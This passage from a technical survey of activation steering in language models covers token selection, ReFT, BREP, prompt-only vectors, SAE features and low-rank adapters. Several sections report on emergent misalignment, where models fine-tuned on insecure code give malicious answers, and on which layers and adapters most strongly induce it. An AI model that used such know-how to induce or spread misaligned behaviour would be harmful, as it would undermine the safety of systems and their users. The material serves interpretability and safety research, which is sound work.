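In the last column, skipping a random fifth of the tokens was barely better than steering them all, but skipping the fifth that were already most aligned removed most of the damage. Much of the harm in this test therefore seems to come from pushing activations that were already well aligned.

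Judges also preferred the better-placed interventions. With half the tokens steered, GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one 57.1% of the time for CFP, 56.2% for CLABS and 50.1% for random selection, compared with 43.2% when every token was steered. The difference between CFP and CLABS is well within the margin of error, so the record of recent tokens seems worth adding only when few tokens are steered. The evidence for both methods comes from one research group, two base models and three behaviours that can each appear in almost any sentence.

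### Where a prompt has its effect

Ordinary prompting also gives evidence about which tokens to steer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models write replies under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic. They then ran each reply through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference at each token shows how strongly the instruction acts there.

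The effect of a successful prompt was very uneven across tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn either towards or away from sycophancy. Many other tokens hardly changed, whereas a constant vector adds the same shift at every token.

The effect also varied by layer. To isolate each layer's contribution, Heyman and Vandeputte kept the changes from earlier layers but blocked that layer's access to the instruction. Some layers contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the user's question, and these alternated with layers that acted on many tokens. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large contribution or the one just after it. This could help narrow down the candidate layers when a prompt already produces the behaviour.

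Heyman and Vandeputte used the uneven pattern to build a better intervention. In place of one coefficient, a small trained function computes one for each token from its activation h:

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The coefficient is zero wherever w · h + b is negative, so the function can learn not to steer some tokens. Both this version and the constant one were trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused. With a single steered layer and coherence held at 80 out of 100, the function raised the average score for three personality traits from 79.3 to 91.1 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. With every layer steered, the constant version did about as well. Later layers can also partly correct a constant vector. After constant steering at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, the changes at layer 26 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern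 from the prompt.

In the same experiments, steering both the question and the reply made no substantial difference compared with steering the reply alone. Each version used its own coefficient, chosen by search to give the required coherence. With the strength adjusted this way, steering the user's question seems to add little for traits like these.

### Choosing a token set

For an ordinary steering vector, the choice depends mainly on how long the behaviour has to last without help from the text.

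| Aim | Token set to try first |
|---|---|
| A decision made in the opening words, such as refusal | Last prompt token |
| A tone or format that tends to continue once begun | Last prompt token and the first four reply tokens |
| A subject that must recur in a long reply | Last prompt token and all reply tokens |
| The same, when steering every token harms the text too much | The less aligned half of those tokens |
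| A behaviour tied to a particular word in the prompt | That word and the tokens just after it, each with its own layer sweep |

Steering the whole prompt is rarely the best first choice with these vectors, because only a narrow range of coefficients is usable and the steering may obscure the request. This advice doesn't apply to vectors trained specifically for prompt tokens.

The best choice can depend on reply length. Steering only the first tokens of the reply may work for a 50-token answer, but the effect may fade over 500 tokens. An average score for the whole reply can hide this fading, while separate scores for the first and last quarters will show it. If the concept is strong at first and weak at the end, steering more of the reply works better than increasing the coefficient, which would steer the opening even more strongly.

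How much quality loss is acceptable matters most when steering is always on, even for requests unrelated to the concept. In that case, a short prefix is the easiest option to test because it needs no extra training and no rule for selecting tokens. If its effect is too weak, CFP is an alternative that adds only one dot product per token and a threshold to set.

Each token set also needs its own coefficient grid, and the grid for the last prompt token may have to go more than ten times higher than the one for all tokens.

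## Training an intervention that acts on a few prompt tokens

An ordinary steering vector often has little effect when applied to only a few prompt tokens, because its construction doesn't account for what later tokens read from the key-value cache. Training an intervention while applying it only to those tokens favours changes that later tokens can pick up through attention.

### How ReFT chose its tokens

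*ReFT* used this approach in 2024 to adapt models to whole tasks. It treated the location as four settings to tune:

- the number p of tokens to edit at the start of the prompt (the prefix)
- the number s to edit at the end (the suffix)
- the set of layers
- whether the tokens in a layer share one edit or each get their own.

Sharing edits across token positions greatly reduces the number of trained parameters. With p = s = 4 and eight layers, there are 64 interventions if the edits are separate and eight if they are shared. At rank 4 and d = 4,096, separate edits have about 2.1 million trained parameters and shared edits have about 262,000. When a prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, the prefix gets at most half of them, rounded down, and the suffix gets at most half, rounded up. For example, a seven-token prompt with p = s = 5 has three prefix tokens and four suffix tokens.

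*ReFT* selected its settings on problems set aside from the training data of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. It kept these settings for commonsense questions but halved the number of passes over the training data. With LLaMA-1 7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tasks, against 74.7% for LoRA, but on arithmetic it averaged 42.6%, against LoRA's 46.9%.

The settings came from maths problems, so a badly chosen location probably doesn't explain the weak arithmetic. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt loses influence over a long worked solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did better than LoRA on open-ended instructions, where replies are also long. Another possible reason is that one wrong number makes a solution incorrect, while a judge may still rate a reply highly if it contains a clumsy sentence.

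### Early reply tokens in mathematical reasoning

*Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause of these failures, mainly in RED, a relative of LoReFT that multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned scale and adds a learned vector b at every layer. In one test, a model with RED began the solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and the original model finished them. Short openings from RED lowered accuracy slightly, and longer ones lowered it more.

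The edits also interfered with numbers. Language models represent the size of a number roughly along one direction, and many of RED's learned changes had a large component in that direction. Shifts of more than 0.04 along it caused over five errors per 1,000 additions.

BREP makes three changes: it trains on only the first 64 tokens of each solution, edits only about the first eight reply tokens, and uses a controller to limit the length of b. The controller reduces the weight of the training loss as b approaches a target length. The "prefix" in BREP's name is the start of the reply, whereas ReFT's prefix is the start of the prompt.

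On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 80.0% without training, 73.8% with RED and 82.8% with BREP. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3%, 82.9% and 91.6% in the same three conditions. The two Qwen3 models already scored above 95%, and BREP raised their scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Part of the gain came from stopping early. When Liang and colleagues removed the eight-token limit in Llama 3 8B and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.4% on GSM8K and from 42.7% to 37.6% on harder problems. The exact limit is less certain:

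| Reply tokens edited | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 80.7 |

If each figure comes from the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, its standard error is about one percentage point, so the scores for 4, 8 and 32 tokens are too close to tell apart. The highest score, 82.8%, is also the one reported in the main comparison, which suggests that the setting was chosen partly by its results on the test problems.

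BREP helped most with numerical errors. With RED, Llama 3 8B made 114 errors, of which 52 were in calculation or in keeping track of the given numbers and 62 were in reasoning. With BREP, it made 81 errors, 29 numerical and 52 in reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the model's handling of numbers less, and a smaller part came from better openings.

### The prompt-only steering vector

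*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies ReFT's choice of tokens to concept steering. Its prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) is a single trained vector, added at one layer to the first p and last s tokens of the prompt. In the paper's notation, p2+s2 means the first two and last two tokens, p4 means only the first four, and s4 means only the last four.

In Gemma 2, the two prefix tokens in p2+s2 are a marker that begins the text and a marker that opens the user's turn, and the two suffix tokens are the word "model" and a newline. None of them belongs to the user's request. The prefix tokens are the same in every prompt and can't attend to anything after them, so their edited keys and values don't vary between prompts either. The suffix tokens come after the request, so they can carry information about it.

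#### Training the coefficient with the direction

Most trained steering vectors need a coefficient search afterwards. Bao and colleagues train the coefficient α and the direction v together. This may look redundant, since the model receives only the product αv. Splitting it in two makes the size of each training step easier to control. The Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm, changes each trained number by roughly its learning rate at each step. The product then changes by

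Δ(αv) = v Δα + α Δv + Δα Δv

Training becomes unstable if these three terms grow with the model's width d, and either α or v hardly learns if they shrink. Bao and colleagues show that the terms stay at a constant scale if the product of the two learning rates stays constant as d changes and the starting values of α and v are no larger in scale than their learning rates. They draw each coordinate of v from a normal distribution with variance λ/d and start α at β√d, so the coordinates of αv typically start at about β√λ at any width. With d = 4,096, β = 2 and λ = 1, α starts at 128, the coordinates of v at about 1/64, and those of αv at about 2.

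The analysis shows how the settings should scale with width but does not give values for β, λ and the learning rates. Those values come from a grid search, and the results depended heavily on them. Getting the best concept scores required β above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v.

Tuning the settings for joint training is worthwhile only for many concepts. Bao and colleagues estimate that it can take up to 768 extra runs, but joint training avoids testing 14 coefficients for each finished vector, so the saved tests offset the extra runs at about 55 vectors. Someone who wants a vector for a single concept would do better to use published settings, or to train the vector in the usual way and search for its coefficient.

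#### Why a full-sequence vector doesn't transfer

A vector trained to act on the full sequence needs a larger coefficient when it is applied only to the prompt, because it acts on fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues argue that its direction is also wrong for the prompt. For the same concept, full-sequence and prompt-only vectors had cosine similarities below 0.25, while full-sequence vectors trained with two different objectives had similarities above 0.5. At a similarity of 0.25, only about 6% of each vector's squared length lies along the other.

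Another difference is that a full-sequence vector can steer every token of the reply directly, while a prompt-only vector has to change the prompt's cached keys and values in a way that leads the model to express the concept many tokens later, without further steering.

A transferred vector may work even when similarity is low. The refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues worked through largely the same connections despite low similarities, and a difference-in-means vector at the last prompt token can be enough to start a refusal. But for a subject that must keep appearing in the reply, it is safer to assume that a new location needs a new vector.

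### Which prompt tokens work best

Bao and colleagues compared locations by training vectors for ten AxBench concepts per model, with 72 example replies for each concept. They used layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5 32B, and averaged results over three random seeds. The table gives the best overall scores, then the best concept scores, both out of 2.

| Tokens edited | Overall, Gemma 2 2B | Overall, Gemma 2 9B | Overall, Qwen2.5 32B | Concept, Gemma 2 2B | Concept, Gemma 2 9B | Concept, Qwen2.5 32B |
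|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Full prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| p4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| s4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| p1+s1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| p2+s2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| p4+s4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.30 |

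Steering the full prompt gave the highest concept scores in all three models but low overall scores. A concept can therefore appear strongly in a reply even when the intervention doesn't edit the reply's tokens. Bao and colleagues suggest that the edited cache draws attention to the concept and away from the request. A model's overall and concept scores can come from different training settings, so Qwen's scores of 0.88 and 1.58 may not come from the same full-prompt vector.

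Intervening on the first two and last two prompt tokens (p2+s2) gave the best overall score in every model, beating the full sequence by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.23. It beat p4+s4, which uses four tokens at each end, by only 0.01 to 0.03, too little to mean much with ten concepts. In a larger test, the standard deviation of scores across concepts was about 0.37, which would make the standard error of a ten-concept average about 0.12. Comparing locations on the same concepts removes some of this noise, but p2+s2 is still a sensible default and not clearly the best choice.

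Most of the intervention's effect seems to come from suffix tokens. Intervening on four suffix tokens (s4) beat intervening on four prefix tokens (p4) in every model, probably because the reply follows the suffix directly and most prefix tokens attract little attention. Using two of each (p2+s2) clearly helped in Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 0.92 against 0.77 for s4, but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison doesn't show how much the first token adds to the last one alone, because the smallest sets had two tokens.

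### What steering costs in ability

Bao and colleagues also gave steered models questions from tinyGSM8K, a shortened version of GSM8K, with five worked examples in each prompt. In a separate test of robustness, GPT-4o mini rewrote ordinary requests so that they forbade the steered concept. For example, a request for places to visit in November became one that ruled out any mention of night-time. A high score means the reply was good and still contained the concept.

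The table gives maths accuracy in percent, then the overall score under contrary instructions, averaged over 50 concepts. The vectors come from language-modelling training, which makes the example replies more probable.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 / – | 93.0 / – | 97.0 / – |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 61.0 / 0.10 | 88.6 / 0.08 | 93.4 / 0.13 |
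| Full sequence | 10.7 / 0.59 | 8.6 / 0.79 | 6.6 / 0.91 |
| Full sequence, 80% coefficient | 16.7 / 0.30 | 32.4 / 0.33 | 32.7 / 0.67 |
| Full sequence, 50% coefficient | 33.6 / 0.10 | 75.2 / 0.12 | 82.0 / 0.15 |
| p2+s2 | 50.5 / 0.43 | 68.4 / 0.58 | 78.2 / 0.71 |

In Gemma 2 9B, full-sequence steering cut maths accuracy from 93.0% to 8.6%, while prompt-only steering cut it to 68.4%. Results were similar when the vectors were trained to make the model prefer replies with the concept over neutral ones, with accuracy at 4.2% for the full sequence and 66.8% for p2+s2.

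The difference was less consistent on tinyMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 2 9B scored 74.0% without steering, 54.2% with full-sequence steering and 55.4% with p2+s2. Qwen scored 74.0%, 41.1% and 58.4% under the same conditions. Full-sequence steering can introduce errors at many more points in a worked solution than in a short answer.

Changes in attention may explain some of the damage. Bao and colleagues compared the attention weights in the layer just after the edit, using one concept and one request in Gemma 2 2B. With full-sequence steering, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mostly to the first token. Prompt-only steering left the overall pattern similar to the unsteered model's. This single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

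Steering the full sequence at half the coefficient preserved more maths accuracy than p2+s2 in the two larger models, but hardly any of the concept remained under contrary instructions. At 80% of the coefficient, full-sequence steering was worse than p2+s2 in all three models, both at preserving maths accuracy and at resisting contrary instructions. Full-sequence steering at full strength resisted contrary instructions best.

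Whether an intervention should resist instructions in the prompt depends on its purpose. A model that refuses harmful requests should keep refusing when a prompt tells it not to, but one that keeps mentioning bridges should presumably stop when a user asks it to.

### Why long prompts are a problem

The prompts in the location experiment averaged 21, 17 and 13 tokens for the three models, while those in tinyGSM8K averaged about 1,000. If attention were spread equally across the prompt, four steered tokens would receive 20% of it in a 20-token prompt but only 0.4% in a 1,000-token prompt, so there is no reason to expect a vector trained on short prompts to suit long ones.

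Bao and colleagues scored the maths replies for the concept as well. Here are the concept and overall scores:

| Tokens edited | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 1.18 / 0.66 | 0.96 / 0.64 | 1.02 / 0.75 |
| p2+s2 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 1.04 |

In the Gemma models, the prompt-only vectors had lost much of their effect, so they may have preserved some of the maths accuracy only because the intervention was barely working. The comparison is cleaner in Qwen because the concept scores were equal. Maths accuracy there was 78.2% with p2+s2 and 6.6% with the full sequence.

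Prompt length may not be the only cause of the weaker effect. The long prompts also contained five worked examples without the concept, and models tend to copy the style of their examples. Testing a long document followed by an ordinary question would separate the two explanations. Qwen's result also doesn't show that model size alone solves the problem, because Qwen was the only model of its family in the test.

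The vectors for some concepts failed even with short prompts. The ten lowest-scoring concepts in Gemma 2 2B were all about code or maths, such as end-of-comment markers and string concatenation, although only a third of all the concepts are. Six of the ten had a concept score of 0 and none scored above 0.2, so their vectors almost always failed to introduce the concept at all.

### Training one in practice

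1. Collect requests unrelated to the concept and write or generate replies that include it. AxBench's 72 examples are a reasonable start. In Gemma 2 2B, three examples gave an overall score of only 0.44, and scores generally rose with more. The requests should include the prompt lengths, system prompts and worked examples that the model will meet in use.
2. Choose a middle layer of the residual stream, or train at two or three layers and compare them. Each layer needs its own training run.
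3. Find the first two and last two tokens after adding the model's chat formatting. When a program processes several prompts together, it often fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, and an edit meant for the start can land on the padding. ReFT's rule for short prompts prevents the two ends from overlapping.
4. Train α and v on the reply tokens' prediction error, with the model's own weights fixed. Training usually runs the prompt and reply through the model together, so the program must restrict the edit to the four prompt tokens. Otherwise it trains a different intervention from the one it will use.
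5. Start from settings that have worked. For p2+s2 with language-modelling training, Bao and colleagues settled on λ = 8, a learning rate of 0.04 for v and 12 passes over the data in all three models. The best β was 2 or 4. The best learning rate for α was 10 in two models and 0.1 in the third, so it needs a search first.
6. Save α and v together. A quick test at 0.8 and 1.2 times the trained coefficient will show whether training stopped far from a good value.

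### Checks before relying on it

The most important check is whether the intervention still works on long prompts. Testing the same requests after 0, 200, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of unrelated text shows where the concept begins to fade. If it fades at prompt lengths that are common in normal use, the obvious remedy to try is training on longer prompts, though Bao and colleagues did not test this. If that doesn't work, the fallback is to steer reply tokens as well.

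Testing an intervention on new requests matters as much as testing it on new lengths. Bao and colleagues found that even a rank-1 ReFT intervention in Gemma 2 2B could overfit its 72 training examples, steering those requests but failing on others. A steering vector has fewer trained parameters, but good results on the training requests are still little evidence that it will work on new ones.

Ability tests should score each reply for both accuracy and expression of the concept. If the replies are accurate but don't express the concept, the intervention has stopped working. The marking rules can also understate ability. On tinyGSM8K, a model steered towards programming sometimes wrote correct code for a problem without stating the answer, and Bao and colleagues marked that as wrong.

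In a conversation with several turns, the end of the prompt moves with every new message, so the program can edit the suffix once or at each turn. A single edit gets further from the reply as the conversation continues, and its effect may weaken. Editing at each turn keeps the vector next to the reply, but edited tokens accumulate in the cache, and a coefficient trained for four tokens may become too strong. Scoring the concept and fluency at each turn of a ten-turn test would reveal either problem.

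The last check is to test the intervention against a request that contradicts it, placed first in the system prompt and then in the user's message. If the behaviour has to persist despite such a request, full-sequence steering is the stronger candidate, but the resulting loss of accuracy needs to be measured on the tasks the model will do.

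## Why the best location differs between steering vectors, SAE features and low-rank adapters

Most of the layer results so far come from steering vectors. They may not carry over to SAE features or low-rank adapters, because each method gets its directions differently. A difference-in-means vector is computed from activations on example texts, while a trained vector is optimized to make the model produce target replies. An SAE feature comes from an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations. A low-rank adapter is also trained on target replies, but it can compute a different edit at every token and spread its edits across many layers.

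### Vectors from examples and vectors from training

A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between texts with the concept and texts without it. Some of these differences affect what the model writes next, but others, such as longer sentences or a more formal tone, only accompany the concept, and later layers may not use them. Training, by contrast, adjusts a vector based only on how it changes the probability of the target replies.

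A small edit makes the distinction precise. Let g be the gradient of a reply's log-probability with respect to the activation at one layer, which is the direction in which a small change raises that probability fastest. Adding αv changes the log-probability by approximately

α v · g

Training turns v towards the average of g over the example replies. A difference in means is computed without using g, so it works well only at layers where the two happen to point in similar directions. In an invented example, activations have two coordinates, the later layers use only the first to produce the concept, and g has length 1 at both layers. The effects below are for vectors scaled to length 1.

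| Layer | Difference in means | Its effect | Effect of a trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 16 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A sweep with differences in means would strongly favour layer 16, while a sweep with trained vectors would show no preference.

In a real model, the gap should be widest near the first and last layers. Training may still find a change in an early layer that later layers turn into the concept, and it can fit a vector in a late layer to the few layers that remain, as the results of Sinii and colleagues suggest.

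The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. On AxBench, moving from layer 20 to layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B lowered the score of the difference in means by about half and that of a trained rank-1 vector by about a third. Two layers are too few to locate a peak for either method. The trained vector had to both detect and produce the concept, so its direction did not depend on output alone. For refusal, the best layers may well be the same, since Cheng and colleagues found that dissimilar vectors, trained and untrained, worked through largely the same connections.

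### Steering with one SAE feature

Using published SAE features limits the choice of layers to those with a trained SAE. Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models but only layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B model. Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B cover every fourth layer from 3 to 27.

An open reproduction of the Golden Gate demonstration used the Llama dictionaries to make the 8B chat model talk about the Eiffel Tower. A search of the feature labels found 19 candidates across all seven layers. The experimenters chose layer 15 because it is near the middle of the model and had one feature that clearly responded to the tower. They then searched over coefficients only at that layer, so the experiment shows that layer 15 can work but gives little evidence about whether it is the best choice.

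The usable range of coefficients was narrow. The replies began to mention the tower at a coefficient of about 0.5, roughly twice the feature's largest activation on ordinary text, but a somewhat larger coefficient reduced them to repeated letters. At the best setting, 400 replies averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with an overall score of 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt asking for the tower. Clamping improved the concept score without harming the other two, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found in Gemma. Steering eight tower features at once, in layers 11 to 23, barely helped.

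### Input features and output features

An SAE feature with a clear label can still steer badly. Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that these texts are a poor guide to the feature's effect on the model's output. They call a feature an input feature if it responds to particular tokens in the text, and an output feature if strengthening it makes the model write particular tokens.

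To measure both roles, they first represent the feature as a list of tokens. They normalise its decoder direction, multiply it by the matrix that turns final vectors into vocabulary scores (a projection called the logit lens), and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then take the token that activates the feature most strongly in each of 20 to 100 sentences. The input score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list, so 40 out of 50 gives a score of 0.8.

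The output score requires a single steered pass. Arad and colleagues give the model the words "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on that text. They then find the listed token that ranks highest as the next word and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The first factor rarely matters. In a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a token with a probability of 1% ranks 100th at worst, so the factor is above 0.999. The output score is therefore close to the rise in probability of the best listed token, and a rise from 0.1% to 40% gives about 0.4.

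Two features from Gemma 2 illustrate the difference:

| | Layer 8, "primary" | Layer 22, "hair" |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering of "She saw a" | A teacher responsible for teaching her son | A girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess |
| Strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The layer 8 feature may mark the current word as "primary". The later layers would then predict the word that usually follows it, which would explain why strong steering makes the model mostly repeat "school" and only occasionally produce "primary".

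Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

The usual advice is to steer in the middle layers, and the low scores there may only reflect the limits of the test. It measures effects on the next word, which favours late features because they act almost directly on the next-token scores. A middle-layer feature for an abstract concept could change the subject of a whole reply without making any one word likely after "In my experience,". The depth pattern is therefore good evidence against steering with most early features, but weak evidence for preferring late features to middle ones.

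Features that score high on both measures are less useful than their output scores suggest. One at layer 18 of the 2B model has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it repeatedly produced "lenses". Such features tend to produce words that commonly appear next to the concept's name.

### The gain from selecting by output score

Choosing features by output score helps even among late layers, so the gain doesn't come only from depth. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. Across the later layers, the average was about 0.8 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with the highest output scores. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. But the count uses the same 20 listed tokens as the output score, so the two measures would partly agree even if the steered text were poor.

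A second test on Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem by using AxBench concepts and a judge model. The table gives the average overall score for the features that passed each threshold.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline gain of two to three times comes from comparing the last row with the SAE scores in AxBench, which are 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Compared with the first row, which comes from the same experiment as the last row, the gain is 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31.

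Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores exceed AxBench's because of different sampled instructions or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o mini. The order of averaging probably also contributes. AxBench computes an overall score for each reply, whereas Arad and colleagues average each subscore over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower result. For the Eiffel Tower replies, averaging the subscores first raises the score from 0.44 to 1.00.

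The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the threshold, so the higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts. The practical use of the output score is to choose among several features for the same concept. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card.

Layer 31 did better when all features were included, but layer 20 did better when only the strongest output features were kept. Layer 20's lead may partly be luck, because a strict threshold leaves fewer features and the two layers have different ones. Still, a sweep that selects one feature per layer by its label could easily pick the wrong layer. It is safer to choose the best feature at each layer before comparing layers.

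Selecting features by their measured effect also works without a list of words. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o and took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after such training. They steered the original model with each one, then kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of replies incoherent. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment ranked only tenth by its rise in activity. They steered at the layer where they had trained the dictionary, so their results don't compare layers.

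### Using a feature outside its own layer

An SAE feature's decoder direction f has the same dimension d as the residual stream at every layer, so a program can add αf at any layer, not only the one the SAE was trained on. Clamping is harder to move to another layer because it needs the feature's current activation z, and an encoder trained on one layer may compute z inaccurately from another layer's activations.

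In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) took SAE feature directions from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, but added them at layer 33 during generation because this gave "higher-quality results". They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it.

A direction from layer 50 may also work when added at layer 33 because the residual stream is a running sum. Any part of the added vector that the blocks in between don't cancel reaches layer 50 unchanged, along with anything those blocks computed from it. This explanation is conjecture, and the direction could mean something different at layer 33.

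McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing which one gave favourable results could introduce bias, though they chose it before their main ablation experiments. Their aim matters even more, because they were studying how often a model steered towards irrelevant topics would break off, announce a mistake and return to the question, which happened successfully in 3.8% of replies. For Gemma 2 27B, they tried layers 22 and 34 and chose layer 22 because it produced more of these recoveries. Recoveries are failures in a concept intervention, so although the Llama case shows that a feature can have a strong effect 17 layers before its own, layer 33 might be a worse place to steer when the goal is to keep a concept in the reply.

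A fair test would add the same direction at both layers and search for the best coefficient separately for each layer and each feature. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all features, the share of replies with a restart peaked at 2.7%, compared with 7.4% when they calibrated the strength for each feature. A single strength pushed some features too hard and others too little.

### A layer sweep with a trained SAE-feature adapter

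Instead of strengthening one feature by a fixed amount, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained an adapter to adjust many features at each token. For feature i, the adapter computes a signal z_i from the activation h and compares it with a learned threshold τ_i:

v_i = sign(z_i) · max(0, |z_i| − τ_i)

Φ(h) = h + Σ_i v_i f_i

With a threshold of 0.5, signals of 2, 0.3 and −2 give adjustments of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the adapter can strengthen a feature, leave it unchanged or weaken it. The full version also prevents any feature's activity from falling below zero.

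Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter to assign higher probability to replies people prefer than to rejected ones. They tried layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Layer 12 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.94, which matched their expectation that middle layers suit high-level behaviour. After a similar sweep, they also chose layer 12 in the 9B model, which is 29% of the way through its 42 layers, compared with 46% in the 2B model.

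Each layer has its own SAE dictionary, so the sweep by Ferrao and colleagues varied the dictionary along with the layer. At each layer, they used the sparsest available dictionary of a fixed size. They also present a classifier's accuracy as independent support for layer 12. The classifier distinguished preferred from rejected replies 54.75% of the time at layer 12, 54.00% at layer 6 and 53.00% at layer 18. With 200 validation examples, the standard error is at least 2.5 points, so these differences are too small to rank the layers.

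The choice of dictionary may matter as much as the choice of layer. With two different adapters at layer 12, the 2B model reached almost the same preference loss (2.58 and 2.60) but solved 7.1% and 44.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 53.5% for the unmodified model. Comparing the adapters by loss alone would have missed this gap. The adapters differed both in their dictionaries and in whether features could go below zero, so either difference could be responsible.

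Ferrao and colleagues also tested constant vectors at layer 12, computed from preferred replies minus rejected ones. The best had a loss of 5.64, or 5.39 when they took the difference in feature space. The adapter reached 2.58 at the same location, so its advantage must come from its form and training. Oddly, a coefficient of 0.1 lowered the constant vectors' loss from 6.99 to 5.69, but a coefficient twenty times larger lowered it by only another 0.05. Some of the first drop may come from a difference in how they evaluated the unmodified model.

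### Low-rank adapters at a single layer

The simplest LoRA update is close to a steering vector. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the update is

BAx = (a · x) b

If the adapted matrix writes to the residual stream, a rank-one adapter adds a fixed direction b, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the token. Apart from that coefficient, the adapter and a steering vector have similar requirements, so we might expect their best layers to be close together.

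The most direct evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the side effect that Wang and colleagues studied. For this behaviour, steering vectors and adapters had roughly the same best layers. In an informal 2025 report on a 48-layer model, difference-in-means vectors caused the most misalignment in layers 20 to 28, and single-layer adapters also worked best there. Adapters at layers 29 to 31 sometimes learned only the narrow bad behaviour, and learned it poorly. Rank-1 adapters above layer 31 did not work.

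The blog post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes a coarser test in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. Separate adapters were trained on insecure code at layers 21, 31, 41 and 51. Those at layers 21 and 41 caused strong misalignment, while layer 31 had a moderate effect and layer 51 almost none. Testing only four layers isn't enough to tell whether the dip at layer 31 is a property of the model or an accident of training. All the adapters made replies less coherent, especially at layer 21.

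Late-layer adapters, including the one at layer 51, fail even though they edit each reply token directly, which a prompt-only vector such as PrOSV does not do. This suggests that broad misalignment requires further computation after the edit. A late edit might work better for a concept that consists mostly of particular words.

The post also reports an attempt to reduce the adapters to steering vectors by comparing activations with and without each adapter on an unrelated task and averaging the most consistent differences. The resulting vectors partly reproduced the misalignment but reduced coherence more than the adapters did. They needed coefficients of about 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. At layer 51, the vector caused no misalignment even though the adapter's shift was very consistent from token to token, so consistency does not reliably indicate the best layer.

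The gap between the adapter and the vector fits the idea that the token-dependent coefficient matters. It could also come from the unrelated task, where the adapter may not have made the changes that cause misalignment.

### Low-rank adapters spread over many layers

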